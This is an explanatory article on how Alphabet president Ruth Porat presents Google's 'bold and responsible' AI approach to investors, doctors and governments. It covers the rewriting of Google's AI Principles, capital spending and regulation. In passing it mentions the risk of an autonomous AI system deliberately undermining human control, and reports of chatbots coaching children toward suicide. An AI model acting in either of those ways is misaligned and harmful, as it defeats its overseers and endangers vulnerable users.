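# Ruth Porat and Alphabet's "bold and responsible" approach to AI

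## The phrase, Google's AI Principles and Porat's role

Since early 2023, Google has described its approach to artificial intelligence as "bold and responsible," meaning that it aims to pursue the technology's benefits quickly while limiting its harms. Ruth Porat, the president and chief investment officer of Google and its parent company Alphabet, promotes this approach to investors, business leaders, doctors and governments. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of both companies, and James Manyika, Google's senior vice president for technology and society, used the phrase first. Both men based the "responsible" half on the AI Principles, a set of rules for its own work that Google published in 2018 and rewrote in February 2025.

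### Porat's career and duties

Porat started at Morgan Stanley in 1987, advised several technology companies, including Google, on their initial public offerings, and became the bank's chief financial officer in 2010. During the 2008 financial crisis, she led the Morgan Stanley team that advised the US Treasury on the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. She became Google's chief financial officer in May 2015. When Alphabet announced her next job in July 2023, CFO Dive noted that she had held the post longer than any of her predecessors.

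Alphabet created that job, president and chief investment officer, for her. She started on September 1, 2023, and remained finance chief until Anat Ashkenazi succeeded her in 2024. Porat reports to Pichai. She is responsible for "Other Bets", Alphabet's portfolio of businesses outside Google itself, and for the company's investments in countries and communities, including real estate and data centers. She also works with policymakers and regulators on employment, economic opportunity, competitiveness and infrastructure expansion. She was still president and chief investment officer in October 2026, when Lake (2026), in *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI to win*, reported on her appearance at a *Fortune* summit.

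Those duties include neither AI research nor AI safety. The Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, reviews new models and approves their release. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) also describes separate reviews for applications, and a council of senior managers and Alphabet directors that advises on the long-term risks and opportunities of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks). In August 2026 Google was moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs division, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Porat's own influence comes through investment and relations with governments, so when she talks about safeguards, she is mostly describing work that other executives direct.

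### Where the phrase comes from

On February 6, 2023, Pichai introduced Bard, Google's conversational AI service and rival to ChatGPT, to a first group of outside testers. His announcement, *An important next step on our AI journey* (Pichai, 2023), ends with a section headed "Bold and responsible", in which he supports "responsible" first by citing the AI Principles. Google's *Why we focus on AI (and to what end)*, a longer statement from about the same time, uses "boldly and responsibly". Pichai and Manyika signed it with three of the company's research leaders, including DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis.

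That statement is franker than most of what followed. The signatories listed nine ways AI can go wrong, including release "too early or with insufficient testing" and harm to labor markets. They described the AI Principles as putting "beneficial use, users, safety, and avoidance of harms above business considerations". They also wrote that their work on responsible AI should help shape, but not "slow down", innovation that benefits people, a goal that conflicts with this priority whenever avoiding a harm requires a delay.

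Google was under commercial pressure not to delay. Microsoft had already put OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing. But Google had 93% of the world's search market and so had the most to lose from an unreliable product. Around the end of March, Pichai told the *New York Times* that Google would "be bold and ship things" but would be "very responsible" about it. Meyer (2023), in *It's time for Sundar Pichai to step up*, found the restraint "commendable in a way" and asked for an actual plan. In the *Times* interview, Pichai also compared AI to climate change because no one can achieve safety alone, and said this gave him hope that a collective response would come. Meyer thought the comparison should worry people, given how badly the world had coordinated on the climate.

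The phrase became a theme at Google I/O, the company's developer conference, in May 2023. Pichai used it several times in his keynote, according to the summary from Google (2023), and Manyika explained the reasoning behind it in Google's *Being bold on AI means being responsible from the start*. He acknowledged a "natural tension" between boldness and responsibility and argued that the company should embrace it productively. He also argued that a company can be truly bold in the long term only if it is responsible from the start.

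Manyika did not explain why that should hold. The most likely reasoning is that people who see an AI product do damage will lose trust and will not welcome the next one. The earlier statement had called trust critical. This argument is good where harm is visible and quickly affects the company that caused it. It is weaker where the harm falls on outsiders or arrives years later, because a company can then be careless for a long time without consequences.

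His best example was Universal Translator, an experimental service that dubs a video into another language and matches the speaker's lip movements to the new words. It could help people learn from lectures in languages they do not speak, but it could also be misused to make convincing fakes. Google therefore added guardrails and gave access only to authorized partners, which meant that most of the people who might have benefited from the tool could not use it. The other measures in the post, such as watermarks for generated images and automated testing for harmful answers, accompany a product and need not delay or restrict its release.

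Two days later *Marketplace*, the American business radio program, broadcast an interview in which Manyika again said that the two ideas may sound as if they are in tension but that Google could "make productive use of that tension". The interviewer, McCarty Carino (2023), in *Google’s “bold and responsible” approach to AI*, pointed out that some leaders in the field were warning about the destruction of civilization, and asked how Google balanced risks against benefits. Manyika answered with three kinds of risk:

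- **Faulty outputs.** Systems give inaccurate, toxic or biased answers.
- **Misuse.** People turn a useful tool to harmful ends, as when someone uses the translator to make deepfakes.
- **Second-order effects.** The technology changes society in ways that nobody yet fully understands.

Google can test for faulty outputs before a launch and restrict access to limit misuse. Second-order effects are harder to address, and Manyika named no measure against them beyond paying attention. He said that Google asks itself whether it should release something just because it can, and that governments would have to take part.

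### The AI Principles of 2018

Google first published the AI Principles in 2018 as "concrete standards" that would govern its research and products and affect its business decisions. They began with seven objectives. AI should be socially beneficial, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, be built and tested for safety, be accountable to people, respect privacy, uphold high standards of scientific excellence, and be available only for uses that accord with the other principles. A list of four kinds of application that Google would not design or deploy came next:

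1. technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm;
2. weapons, and any other technology whose main purpose or use is to injure people or to help directly in injuring them;
3. surveillance tools that collect or exploit information in breach of international norms;
4. anything built for a purpose that conflicts with generally accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Under the item on overall harm, Google would proceed with a project that posed a material risk of harm only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and it would then add safety constraints. The items on weapons, surveillance and unlawful purposes excluded any project that fell under them, regardless of its benefits.

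These refusals did not rule out all military work. In the same announcement, Google promised to keep working with governments and armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare and search and rescue, and to look for more such work. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) restated the four refusals and added that the list "may evolve" as the company's experience deepened.

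According to the same update, Google carried out more than 500 AI Principles reviews in 2023, over twice as many as the year before. Most covered generative AI being built into products. In one case, reviewers considered whether to let a system generate photorealistic images of people. They weighed the risk of deepfakes and misinformation against the benefit to small businesses and creators who need good, inexpensive images, and agreed to make the technology available with strict testing, filters and other guardrails. Google did not say how much weight the reviewers gave each side.

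### The rewriting of February 2025

On February 4, 2025, Google replaced its seven objectives and the four kinds of AI application it had said it would not pursue with three principles: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and "collaborative progress, together". The first two use the words of its 2023 slogan, "bold and responsible". The new *AI Principles* define "bold" as rapidly innovating and deploying AI in products that benefit people everywhere, contributing to science and helping with humanity's most pressing challenges. "Responsible" means addressing "both user needs and broader responsibilities" while safeguarding users' safety, security and privacy. The two versions compare as follows.

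| Subject | 2018 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits and risks | Proceed where likely benefits "substantially exceed" foreseeable risks and downsides | Nearly the same test, now under "bold innovation" |
| Unfair bias | A separate objective, with a list of sensitive characteristics such as race, gender, income and belief | Half a clause: "avoid unfair bias" |
| Safety | "Appropriately cautious" design, testing in constrained environments, monitoring after release | Rigorous design, testing, monitoring and safeguards; investment in safety and security research; no mention of caution |
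| Accountability | Opportunities for feedback, explanation and appeal; human direction and control | Human oversight, due diligence and feedback; no mention of explanation or appeal |
| Privacy | Notice and consent, transparency, control over the use of data | "Promoting privacy and security" |
| Science | Rigor, integrity, open inquiry, collaboration | Scientific method and open inquiry, plus "rapid iteration" |
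| Harmful or abusive uses | A promise to limit them, with four factors for judging likely uses | No equivalent clause |
| Overall harm | Refusal, subject to weighing | The general test of benefits and risks |
| Weapons | Refusal | No mention |
| Surveillance against international norms | Refusal | No mention |
| International law and human rights | Refusal of technologies whose purpose contravenes them | Oversight "to align with" them |
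| Intellectual property | No mention | Respect for intellectual property rights |
| Other developers | Sharing knowledge through publications and teaching materials | A full principle on tools that let others "innovate boldly" |

Much of the change is compression, and a shorter clause on privacy need not mean less privacy. Removing the refusals, however, changes how products are reviewed. Under the 2018 rules, a reviewer who found that a proposed product was a weapon could reject it without weighing its benefits. Under the 2025 rules, the reviewer has to ask whether the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, and whether the oversight is adequate. The new text does not endorse weapons or surveillance, and it still refers to international law, but whether such a product is allowed now depends on Google's judgment. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), published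 with the new text, calls the weighing of benefits and risks "core to these Principles".

Manyika and Hassabis gave the company's reasons in Google's *Responsible AI*, a post published the same day. They wrote that AI had grown since 2018 from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use. In that time, the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and other bodies had published frameworks that could serve as a common baseline. Manyika and Hassabis also cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" in a complicated geopolitical landscape. They held that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together to build AI that "protects people, promotes global growth, and supports national security".

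The post never mentions weapons or surveillance, so readers have to work out which reasons explain which deletions. The spread of AI and the arrival of outside frameworks are reasons to update a seven-year-old document, but not obviously reasons to remove a refusal to build weapons, which a company can keep however widely AI is used. Only the argument about democracies and national security bears directly on that refusal, because a company that wants to help democratic governments with their security may not want a rule that excludes weapons in advance. Manyika and Hassabis did say that Google would consider whether a project needed custom research or relied on widely available technology, which was also one of the 2018 factors. They also pointed to product policies and terms of service that still prohibit illegal use, among other things. Critics outside the company focused on the missing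 refusals.

On the same day, Google tightened the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's policy for testing its most capable models for severe risks and responding to what it finds. The update recommended stronger security against model theft, set out a procedure for preventing the misuse of dangerous capabilities, and addressed the risk that an autonomous system might deliberately undermine human control. These changes strengthened the "responsible" side, but a framework concerned with what models can do does not replace the refusals removed from the Principles, which had limited what Google would build, and for what purpose, even when the technology worked as intended.

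The Principles do not appear to have changed again in 2026. In its February 2026 report, Google described them as "updated last year" and announced no further revision. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' published policies, recorded no change to the page between its first capture and its latest, on October 21, 2026.

Google has broadened its use of "responsible". In the foreword to the 2026 report, Laurie Richardson, the vice president for trust and safety, wrote that responsibility is "not only about stopping bad outcomes" but also about giving people broad access to AI tools. Google's policy page *Our approach to making AI helpful for everyone* likewise describes responsibility as both reducing risks and helping to improve people's lives. In his 2023 post, Manyika had associated the benefits with boldness and cited responsibility as the reason for withholding Universal Translator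 from the general public. Under the broader definition, withholding a useful tool can itself be irresponsible, so responsibility no longer reliably limits boldness.

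## What Porat tells investors and business leaders

Porat explained Google's caution about AI to investors on March 8, 2023, before she adopted the company's phrase "bold and responsible." She was speaking as finance chief at Morgan Stanley's technology conference, a month after Pichai introduced Bard and shortly before Google opened it to the public. In May 2026, at an event run by the business magazine *Fast Company*, she said that Google wanted to be "bold and responsible" and gave examples of both. In October 2026 she told *Fortune*'s Most Powerful Women Summit that AI's benefits depend on a joint effort to limit its risks. Over the same period, Alphabet's annual capital expenditure, which covers long-lived assets such as data centers and servers, rose from about $30 billion to about $200 billion.

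### Accuracy and trust in 2023

At the Morgan Stanley conference, the bank's analyst Brian Nowak told Porat that investors were sorting companies into AI winners and losers, and that other companies were already putting AI tools into search. According to Alphabet's (2023) transcript, she replied that Google does not launch products "just because there's a new capability or technology available". She said that billions of people trust the company for accurate and timely information, so user testing is a large part of its work.

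She mentioned neither "bold and responsible" nor the AI Principles. Her reason for caution was commercial, since a company with billions of users has a lot of trust to lose. That reason also helped her answer the suspicion that Google was late, and she assured the audience that the company was "on the verge of launching" several products based on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. She described testing in terms of a product's usefulness and adoption, which measure success but reveal little about harm. The clearest safeguard she described was YouTube's use of AI to find and remove content that violates its policies.

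Google also had a financial reason to move gradually. Nowak cited estimates that answering a query with the new models could cost two to three times as much as ordinary paid search. Porat agreed that the models generally need more computing power, but pointed out that Google did not have to use them for every query.

In Alphabet's *2023 Q1 Earnings Call* (2023), held on April 25, Pichai presented the company's safeguards and Porat presented its finances. Pichai said that the AI Principles remained "at the core of all our work", and described a tool that reduces toxic text in the data used to train language models. Both welcomed the merger of Google's two main AI research groups into Google DeepMind. Pichai said the merger would help the company develop the most capable systems "safely and responsibly", while Porat gave its goal as "to accelerate innovation and impact".

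The later calls followed the same pattern. In July, Pichai reported that Google had joined other AI companies in making commitments at the White House, while Porat, in Alphabet's *2023 Q2 Earnings Call* (2023), discussed servers and delays in building data centers. In October, Pichai introduced SynthID, Google's system for marking AI-generated content, as an example of responsible AI. Porat's part of Alphabet's *2023 Q3 Earnings Call* (2023) covers costs and $8 billion of quarterly capital spending. In January 2024, Alphabet reported $11 billion of capital spending for the last quarter of 2023. Porat attributed the increase to "the extraordinary applications of AI" and said that spending in 2024 would be "notably larger". She did not use the phrase "bold and responsible" or refer to the AI Principles in her prepared remarks or answers on any of the four calls.

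This is weak evidence about her own views, because a finance chief's job on an earnings call is to explain the numbers, and no analyst asked her about safety. But it does show that safeguards were not yet part of the financial case for AI she made to investors.

"Responsibly" also had a financial meaning on these calls. In April, Pichai spoke of a commitment to "invest responsibly and with discipline", and in January he said that Google was investing "responsibly" in data centers. On every call, Porat said that Alphabet was "durably" re-engineering its cost base, so that savings on hiring, offices and suppliers could help pay for AI. She also told investors that expenses should not grow faster than revenue, a rule they could check.

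### The bet on search

Google tested AI-written answers in search for about a year before releasing them widely. It opened the Search Generative Experience, as the experiment was called, to volunteers in the United States in May 2023 and to users in India and Japan that August. In May 2024 it began showing the answers, now called AI Overviews, to the general public in the United States. Some were absurd, telling people to eat rocks or to put non-toxic glue in pizza sauce. Shibu (2024) recounted in *‘It’s Extraordinary’* that over the following months Google drew the answers less from forums such as Reddit and more from specialist sites.

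That December, at the Reuters NEXT conference, Porat called the application of AI to search "the biggest bet we continue to make". Search earns most of Alphabet's money, and it is the product for which she had promised accuracy and testing in March 2023. The errors suggest that a long trial with volunteers can miss mistakes that appear once the general public starts asking questions, and that Google then relied partly on fixing mistakes after release. They do not prove that Google skipped the testing. Users can easily notice and report a ridiculous answer about glue, but a plausible but wrong answer about a medicine is harder for them to catch.

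In May 2026 Porat said that AI Mode, a conversational form of Google search, had reached a billion monthly users, and she called the change the biggest evolution of search ever. The financial result is less clear. Search revenue was $63.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $44 billion three years earlier, but its annual growth slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 17% in the second and 12% in the third. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, quoted a portfolio manager who said investors feared AI was "cannibalizing the franchise".

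### "The error that we cannot make"

Brendan Vaughan, editor-in-chief of *Fast Company*, interviewed Porat in May 2026 during Google's developer conference. The aggregator CEOInterviews.AI published a transcript as *The New Rules of AI* (2026), which may differ in places from the recording. Asked about the day's most important announcements, Porat began with new models and the growth of AI in search. She then turned to "the work to protect on the downside" and said, "we want to be bold and responsible".

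Her two examples were SynthID and CodeMender, a Google DeepMind tool that finds and repairs security flaws in software. SynthID makes it harder to pass off a generated image as a photograph, at least where the generator applies the mark and the viewer can check for it. CodeMender can fix a flaw before an attacker exploits it. But, like the watermarks in Manyika's 2023 post, neither requires Google to hold back a powerful new model. CodeMender is also an AI product, and Porat described it as an extension of Google's cybersecurity work, which the company sells to customers.

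Vaughan then asked how she and Pichai decide to spend so much. Porat's answer had several steps:

1. A company cannot afford to miss a "platform shift", a change in the basic technology on which other products run, and AI is the most profound one in living memory.
2. The possible benefits for science, economic growth, healthcare, education and security are very large.
3. Delivering those benefits takes computing capacity, which Google has to build ahead of demand.
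4. Demanding a precise return too early favors quick wins over projects that matter in the long run, so Google tries to project several possible states of the world.
5. Google already has more demand for computing than it can meet, both inside the company and from customers.

She added that spending at this level should come with "a certain level of anxiety and humility", but that missing the shift would be "the error that we cannot make".

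Porat was answering a question about capital, so the error she had in mind was investing too little, and she was not comparing it with releasing something dangerous. Her ranking still affects safety. If falling behind is the one unacceptable mistake, anyone at Google who proposes a delay has to show that the harm avoided is worse than falling behind. The fourth step makes that comparison harder, because it does not require distant benefits to be measured precisely. Porat did not say whether distant or uncertain harms get the same allowance.

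Porat described one case in which caution had delayed Google. Vaughan recalled that the company had invented much of the technology behind chatbots but held it back over false answers "and other AI guardrails and safety issues", and that OpenAI and Microsoft had gained from the delay. Porat agreed that the models were hallucinating, or inventing false statements. She said that Google "stands for quality" and borrowed an example from Pichai, in which a parent asks about giving Tylenol to a child who wakes at night with a fever, and the answer "better be right".

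This is her best example of responsibility as restraint, because Google had something to release and waited. But it has the same limit as Manyika's argument, because a wrong dose would quickly damage Google's reputation, while harm that is slow or falls on outsiders might not. Vaughan had also mentioned other safety issues, but Porat's answer was about quality.

When she described how Google recovered, Porat spoke mostly about speed and long-term investment. Google had been developing its own AI chips for more than a decade and had bought DeepMind in 2014. It combined its research groups to remove what she called "seams" between organizations, and it used Google Labs, a unit for experimental products, to launch or abandon ideas quickly. She advised companies seen as leaders to keep "a healthy level of paranoia," which in context meant staying alert to competitors and executing well.

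### "Fortify the downside risk"

On October 12, 2026, *Fortune* editor-in-chief Alyson Shontell interviewed Porat at the magazine's summit in Santa Barbara. Porat spoke about investing in skilled trades, energy capacity and trust in AI. She also gave her strongest statement of the link between safety and benefit, saying that unless "we" collectively "fortify the downside risk", "we will not have the opportunity to capture the upside" (Brady, 2026, *Alphabet's Ruth Porat brings a pragmatic optimism to the AI race*).

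In May, Porat had presented the protective work as a second kind of achievement, alongside the benefits. Here she made it a precondition, as Manyika had in 2023. The word "collectively" means that companies, governments and others share the duty. That is reasonable for risks that no company can control alone, but it leaves open what Alphabet should do if the others don't do their part.

Shontell also asked what winning would look like for Alphabet. According to Lake, Porat emphasized responsible deployment rather than who is best, and said that anything "not built for the long run won't endure for the long run". That principle can support careful testing. Porat also used it to support early spending, telling the same audience that a company must invest for long-term growth because "by the time you need it, it's too late".

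### Alphabet's spending in numbers

In March 2023 Porat told investors that Alphabet's capital spending that year would be generally in line with 2022, with less spent on offices and more on data centers and servers. In April she raised the forecast to "modestly higher". *Pichai*, a PYMNTS article on Alphabet's second-quarter 2025 results, gives the total for 2024, and *Alphabet's chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning* (Shontell, 2026) gives the next two figures.

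| Year | Capex | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About $30 billion | Vaughan, in *The New Rules of AI* |
| 2023 | Roughly the same | Porat's forecasts to investors |
| 2024 | $52.5 billion | PYMNTS |
| 2025 | $91.4 billion | Shontell |
| 2026 | $195 billion to $205 billion (forecast) | Shontell |
| 2027 | To "increase significantly" | Porat, quoted by Lake |

Alphabet is spending $200 billion a year, or about $550 million a day. Its quarterly capital spending rose more than sixfold between the third quarters of 2023 and 2026, from $8 billion to $51.4 billion, while its revenue grew by about two-thirds. Porat's 2023 rule does not directly forbid this, because accountants spread the cost of a server over several years, though all of it eventually counts as an expense. Anat Ashkenazi, her successor as finance chief, warned in July 2026 that the spending would "continue to put pressure" on profits,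 according to Semafor's *Alphabet’s free cash flow turns negative* (2026).

Alphabet's businesses no longer produce enough cash to pay for the expansion. Tom's Hardware's *Alphabet goes cash flow negative for the first time* reported that the company's operations generated $39.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, while it spent $44.9 billion on capex. Free cash flow, which is operating cash minus capex, was therefore about minus $5.9 billion, the first negative quarter since Alphabet went public in 2004. It fell to minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter. According to a calculation in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026), the company would have to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan for the year.

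Alphabet's finances have changed considerably since Porat described them in 2023. She said then that the company funds its own growth first, then acquisitions and strategic investments, and then returns money to shareholders. In 2023 it had $69 billion of free cash flow and spent $62 billion buying back shares. By July 2026 it had gone two quarters without buying any. It had also announced that it had raised $84.8 billion by selling new shares, and its long-term debt had more than quadrupled in a year, to about $98 billion. Its share price fell 7% after the July results and more than 11% in after-hours trading after the October results.

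One analyst quoted by Gerut argued that investors were worried about how Alphabet would pay for the expansion, and that nobody doubted the demand. Results at Google Cloud, which rents computing power and AI services to other organizations, support the point about demand. Its operating profit rose from $191 million in the first quarter of 2023 to $8.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was double that of a year earlier.

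### The Jefferies warning

A few days before the *Fortune* summit, Chris Wood, global head of equity strategy at the investment bank Jefferies, predicted that the most likely long-term result of the AI boom would be massive capital destruction in the United States. Wood regards China as a technological peer of the US in AI, and Chinese developers offer cheaper models that anyone can download and run. If those models are good enough, large language models become a commodity, customers buy on price, and American companies cannot earn back what they have spent. Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer, had told Shontell that 70% of its usage came from outside China.

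Shontell put this to Porat, who called it "illogical" to say that Google is short of capacity because demand is so strong but cannot make a return on that capacity. She said an attractive return depends on how much value Google adds for its partners, which brings in revenue, and how efficiently it supplies the computing power.

Her reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks the data centers will stand empty, but a less complete answer to Wood. A shortage shows that customers want more computing at today's prices, and Wood was predicting future prices. If cheap models push down what companies can charge, or if several large builders finish their data centers around the same time, the shortage could end before the buildings and chips have paid for themselves. Porat's own two conditions allow for this, since Google could have plenty of customers and still earn too little from each.

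Google has some protection against a fall in the price of models, which Porat could have cited. In July 2023, Pichai said that Google Cloud would offer other companies' models, including open-source ones, alongside its own, so Google can earn money when a customer runs a competitor's model on its machines. In 2026 it also began delivering its own AI chips to customers' data centers. Lower prices would therefore hurt Gemini, Google's own family of models, more than the business of renting and selling hardware. The protection is partial, since customers can also run freely downloadable models on someone else's hardware. Shontell thought that Alphabet could afford the bet and that the greater danger lay with companies that have less money.

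### No comparable limit for safety

In these remarks, Porat gave figures and tests for finance but not for safety. She gave investors capex forecasts, a rule for expense growth and, at the summit, two conditions for a good return. She did not give a budget for safeguards, a level of risk that would stop a launch, or a condition under which Alphabet would slow its spending. The closest she came to a safety threshold was saying that an answer about a child's medicine had "better be right", but she did not say how often a model may be wrong before Google holds it back.

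Some of this is reasonable. Much safety work is staff time and procedures, which capital expenditure figures do not include, and spending more on safeguards does not by itself make a model safe. Porat could also point audiences to rules that other executives manage, such as the Frontier Safety Framework.

Porat's vocabulary comes from finance, where protection against a downside usually has a size: a bank holds a certain amount of capital against losses, and an investor decides in advance how much to risk. Google could naturally measure its own protection in computing power. Porat told Vaughan that the company's biggest challenge is allocating computing capacity among its own needs and those of private and public customers. Safety testing and research also need some of that capacity, which Google then cannot sell or use to train its next model. Investors could use the share that goes to safety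 to see how much of the upside Alphabet gives up to protect against the downside.

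## What Porat tells doctors and governments

Porat is most careful about what AI can do when she talks to doctors, and says most about its risks to politicians. In May 2025 she addressed cancer specialists in Chicago. Before and after that, she spoke to ministers, governors and economists, mostly about growth, jobs, electricity and competition with China. In January 2026 she told an audience in Davos that without protection for children, jobs and affordable energy, "we shouldn't actually have the license" to pursue AI's benefits. The published accounts don't show her discussing AI that helps people build weapons or that escapes human control.

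### The address to oncologists

On May 31, 2025, Porat spoke at the annual meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) as a Google executive and as someone who has had cancer twice. In the edited text of the speech, *AI breakthroughs are bringing hope to cancer research and treatment*, she calls AI a general-purpose technology, the economists' term for a rare invention that changes the whole economy. The benefits of such an invention come from diffusion, its spread into everyday use. The steam engine first pumped water out of mines, and it transformed society only when people put it into ships, trains and factories.

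Porat described four benefits of AI: economic growth, scientific breakthroughs, better healthcare delivery, and cybersecurity. Her main scientific example was AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which more than 2.5 million scientists have used. On healthcare delivery, she described an assistant built by Google and ASCO that answers clinicians' questions from treatment guidelines 80 to 90 pages long.

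Her most measurable example was screening for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Google and its partners in India and Southeast Asia had done more than 700,000 AI-assisted scans and aimed for more than 6 million over the next decade. By October 2026 the total was about 1 million, according to *Google’s Ruth Porat survived cancer twice* (Lake, 2026). These rounded figures imply roughly 220,000 scans a year. At that pace the program would reach about 3 million by 2035, half its goal.

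Porat cautioned that AI is "not a panacea" and works best alongside clinicians. In Google's work on finding breast and other cancers that have spread to the lymph nodes, a pathologist using AI did better than either the pathologist or the algorithm alone. She also said hospitals need privacy and security by design, because data breaches in the previous year had affected more than 80% of the US population.

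She did not mention the most important risk of the guidelines assistant, that it could misstate a guideline. A year later, she used a wrong answer about a child's medicine to explain why Google had held back its chatbot. She did not use the phrase "bold and responsible" or mention the AI Principles in the speech.

Porat has made some of her claims more strongly to other audiences. She told the oncologists that AI made doctors 30% more efficient at documenting explanations to patients. In Davos eight months later, she said nurses and doctors were getting about 30% of their time back. If paperwork takes a third of a doctor's time, as she also told the oncologists, a 30% saving on all of it would free only about a tenth of the working day. She may have had other data for the larger claim, but she cited none.

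Her account of her oncologist's opinion varies in the same way. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet CFO Cites Cancer Experience to Explain AI Optimism* (2024) reported that in January 2024 she recalled him saying AI was the only technology that could democratize healthcare. At the ASCO meeting she quoted the oncologist, Cliff Hudis, as calling it "a critical part" of doing so, and by that September her account was again that it was "the only way." Hudis is now chief executive of ASCO, which works with Google.

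Porat was most careful about promising a cure for cancer when she spoke to oncologists, the people best able to catch an exaggeration. She described a cure to them as a hope and a dream. Five months later, at a business forum in Riyadh, she said that "we should be able to cure cancer in our lifetime" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Google President Ruth Porat*).

### What she means by responsible deployment

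In 2025 an interviewer asked Porat what responsible AI deployment looks like to her. The transcript on the video site Dailymotion does not name the interviewer or the event, but its content matches a session listed in the Bloomberg Philanthropies newsletter *AI, infrastructure, biodiversity, African investments and more*. Francine Lacqua of Bloomberg Television conducted that interview at the Bloomberg Philanthropies Global Forum in New York on September 24, according to Bloomberg Philanthropies.

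Porat replied that with any technology this potent, "you've got to protect and mitigate against the downside", and named three concerns:

- People whose jobs change need help with the transition, so Google trains people to use AI and pays for training electricians.
- The quality of information matters.
- Everyone should have access, so that the "digital divide" between people with and without the internet does not become an "AI divide". Porat was hopeful here, because much of the technology works on a phone.

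Training people to use AI and giving more people access to it both involve deploying it more widely. Only the quality of information could be a reason for Google to hold a product back, and Porat covered it in half a sentence. Her answer fits the broader definition of "responsible" that Google adopted in its 2026 report, which includes spreading AI's benefits.

Lacqua had also asked about countries with less mature rules. These are a hard case for any company's idea of responsibility because the company has to restrain itself there. Porat did not address them, but the interview was almost out of time.

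### Asking for rules

Porat applied Google's phrase to regulation in a Davos interview on January 21, 2025, the day after Donald Trump returned to office and revoked President Biden's order on AI safety. She called for "bold and responsible" rules from the new administration, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet CIO Porat Warns US Lead Over China on AI Not Guaranteed*. She said regulation "needs to be aligned across geographies" and that she would not want to invest under a "patchwork quilt" of different rules.

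A company that operates almost everywhere can reasonably ask countries to align their rules, but identical rules can still be too weak. In the remarks Bloomberg reported, Porat explained how the rules should fit together but not what they should require.

She went further in Davos a year later, on a World Economic Forum panel that Lacqua moderated. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said that chatbots had coached children into suicide, and asked whether growth mattered more than trust. Digital Watch's transcript of the session, *Where Can New Growth Come From?* (2026), records Porat calling Benioff's point "critically important". She described Google's "imperative to be bold and responsible" and said that regulation is "absolutely" needed in some areas to protect the most vulnerable, then made the remark about the license.

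In Davos, Porat made the moral argument that without protection, nobody would deserve the chance to enjoy the benefits, while at the *Fortune* summit that October she predicted that nobody would get that chance. If a company could cause harm and suffer no consequences, only the moral argument would give it a reason to stop. But Porat did not say who should decide that a company has lost its license, or what it would then have to stop doing.

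Porat listed children first among those who need protection, but the measures she then described concerned jobs and energy. When Lacqua asked each panelist what one policy they would adopt as head of state, Porat took the others' proposals as given and chose faster construction of energy infrastructure, with protection for prices.

Google was more specific about children that June in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026). The paper supports federal rules that would require chatbots to filter out sexual and romantic content for children, regularly state that they are not people, and avoid game-like rewards that encourage unhealthy use. Chatbots would also have to pause when a user raises self-harm and direct the user to crisis services.

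### China and chip exports

Porat's most consistent message to governments is that if American companies stay away, other countries will get their technology elsewhere. In October 2024 she accepted an award from the Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy, a center at Purdue University that promotes "trusted" technology. According to the transcript, *Ruth Porat Accepts Krach Institute's Trusted Tech Leadership Award* (2024), she said that political leaders around the world were determined not to miss out on AI and would turn elsewhere if the West was absent. She said one head of state had told her that he loved America and its values, and had then quoted the line "Show me the money" from the film *Jerry Maguire*.

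In January 2026, Porat described what heads of state say: "If the US is not here — we will work with China" (Goswami, 2026, *China could fill AI power vacuum, Google's Porat warns*). Goswami thought the concern was real among AI executives generally but saw "a bit of political expediency at work".

The same reasoning led her to criticize export controls at the 2025 economic summit of the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). The Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days, limiting sales of advanced chips to many countries, including Switzerland and Israel, for national security reasons. Porat called the rule "befuddling" and warned that, together with China's rapid progress, it could undermine America's lead, according to SIEPR's *Google’s ‘radical rethink’* (2025).

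Her argument is strongest for products that a customer can buy elsewhere at similar quality, because refusing to sell those only changes who supplies them. It is weaker for the most advanced chips and models. Porat had told Bloomberg that the West was ahead in chips and "probably a year plus ahead in models", a remark that Bloomberg Government's *DeepSeek Challenges Silicon Valley’s Assumptions About AI Costs* (2025) also quoted. A country that cannot buy the best equipment from the West may have to settle for something worse, which is how export controls are supposed to work. Switzerland and Israel were useful examples for her because few Americans consider them threats. Google also sells what she wants the United States to export, although this does not make her wrong.

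At Stanford she also warned of an electricity shortage and told companies that AI was "the greatest source of vulnerability" for their business models, meaning that competitors who use AI could overtake them. So every danger SIEPR reported from her talk was one of having too little AI or getting it too late.

### Electricity and jobs

When Porat speaks to politicians about the harm AI itself might do, she usually starts with electricity bills and jobs. In February 2026 she addressed state governors at the National Governors Association (NGA) winter meeting. The NGA press release includes a statement, evidently hers, that AI's downside risks are "most notably about energy affordability and jobs". The NGA's *Investing in the American Dream* (2026) reports her view that technology has always eliminated some jobs, changed others and created new ones. She urged the governors to hold private companies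 accountable for keeping energy affordable.

On June 17, 2026, Porat defended data centers at the Economic Club of New York in a conversation with IBM chief executive Arvind Krishna. *Google's Ruth Porat takes a rosy view of AI's impact on communities* (Hinchliffe, 2026) reports that she called a data center a "job creator" and said that each job Google creates there leads to nine more at other companies. She also said that anyone who thinks AI's benefits are worth fighting for has "a responsibility to protect against the downside".

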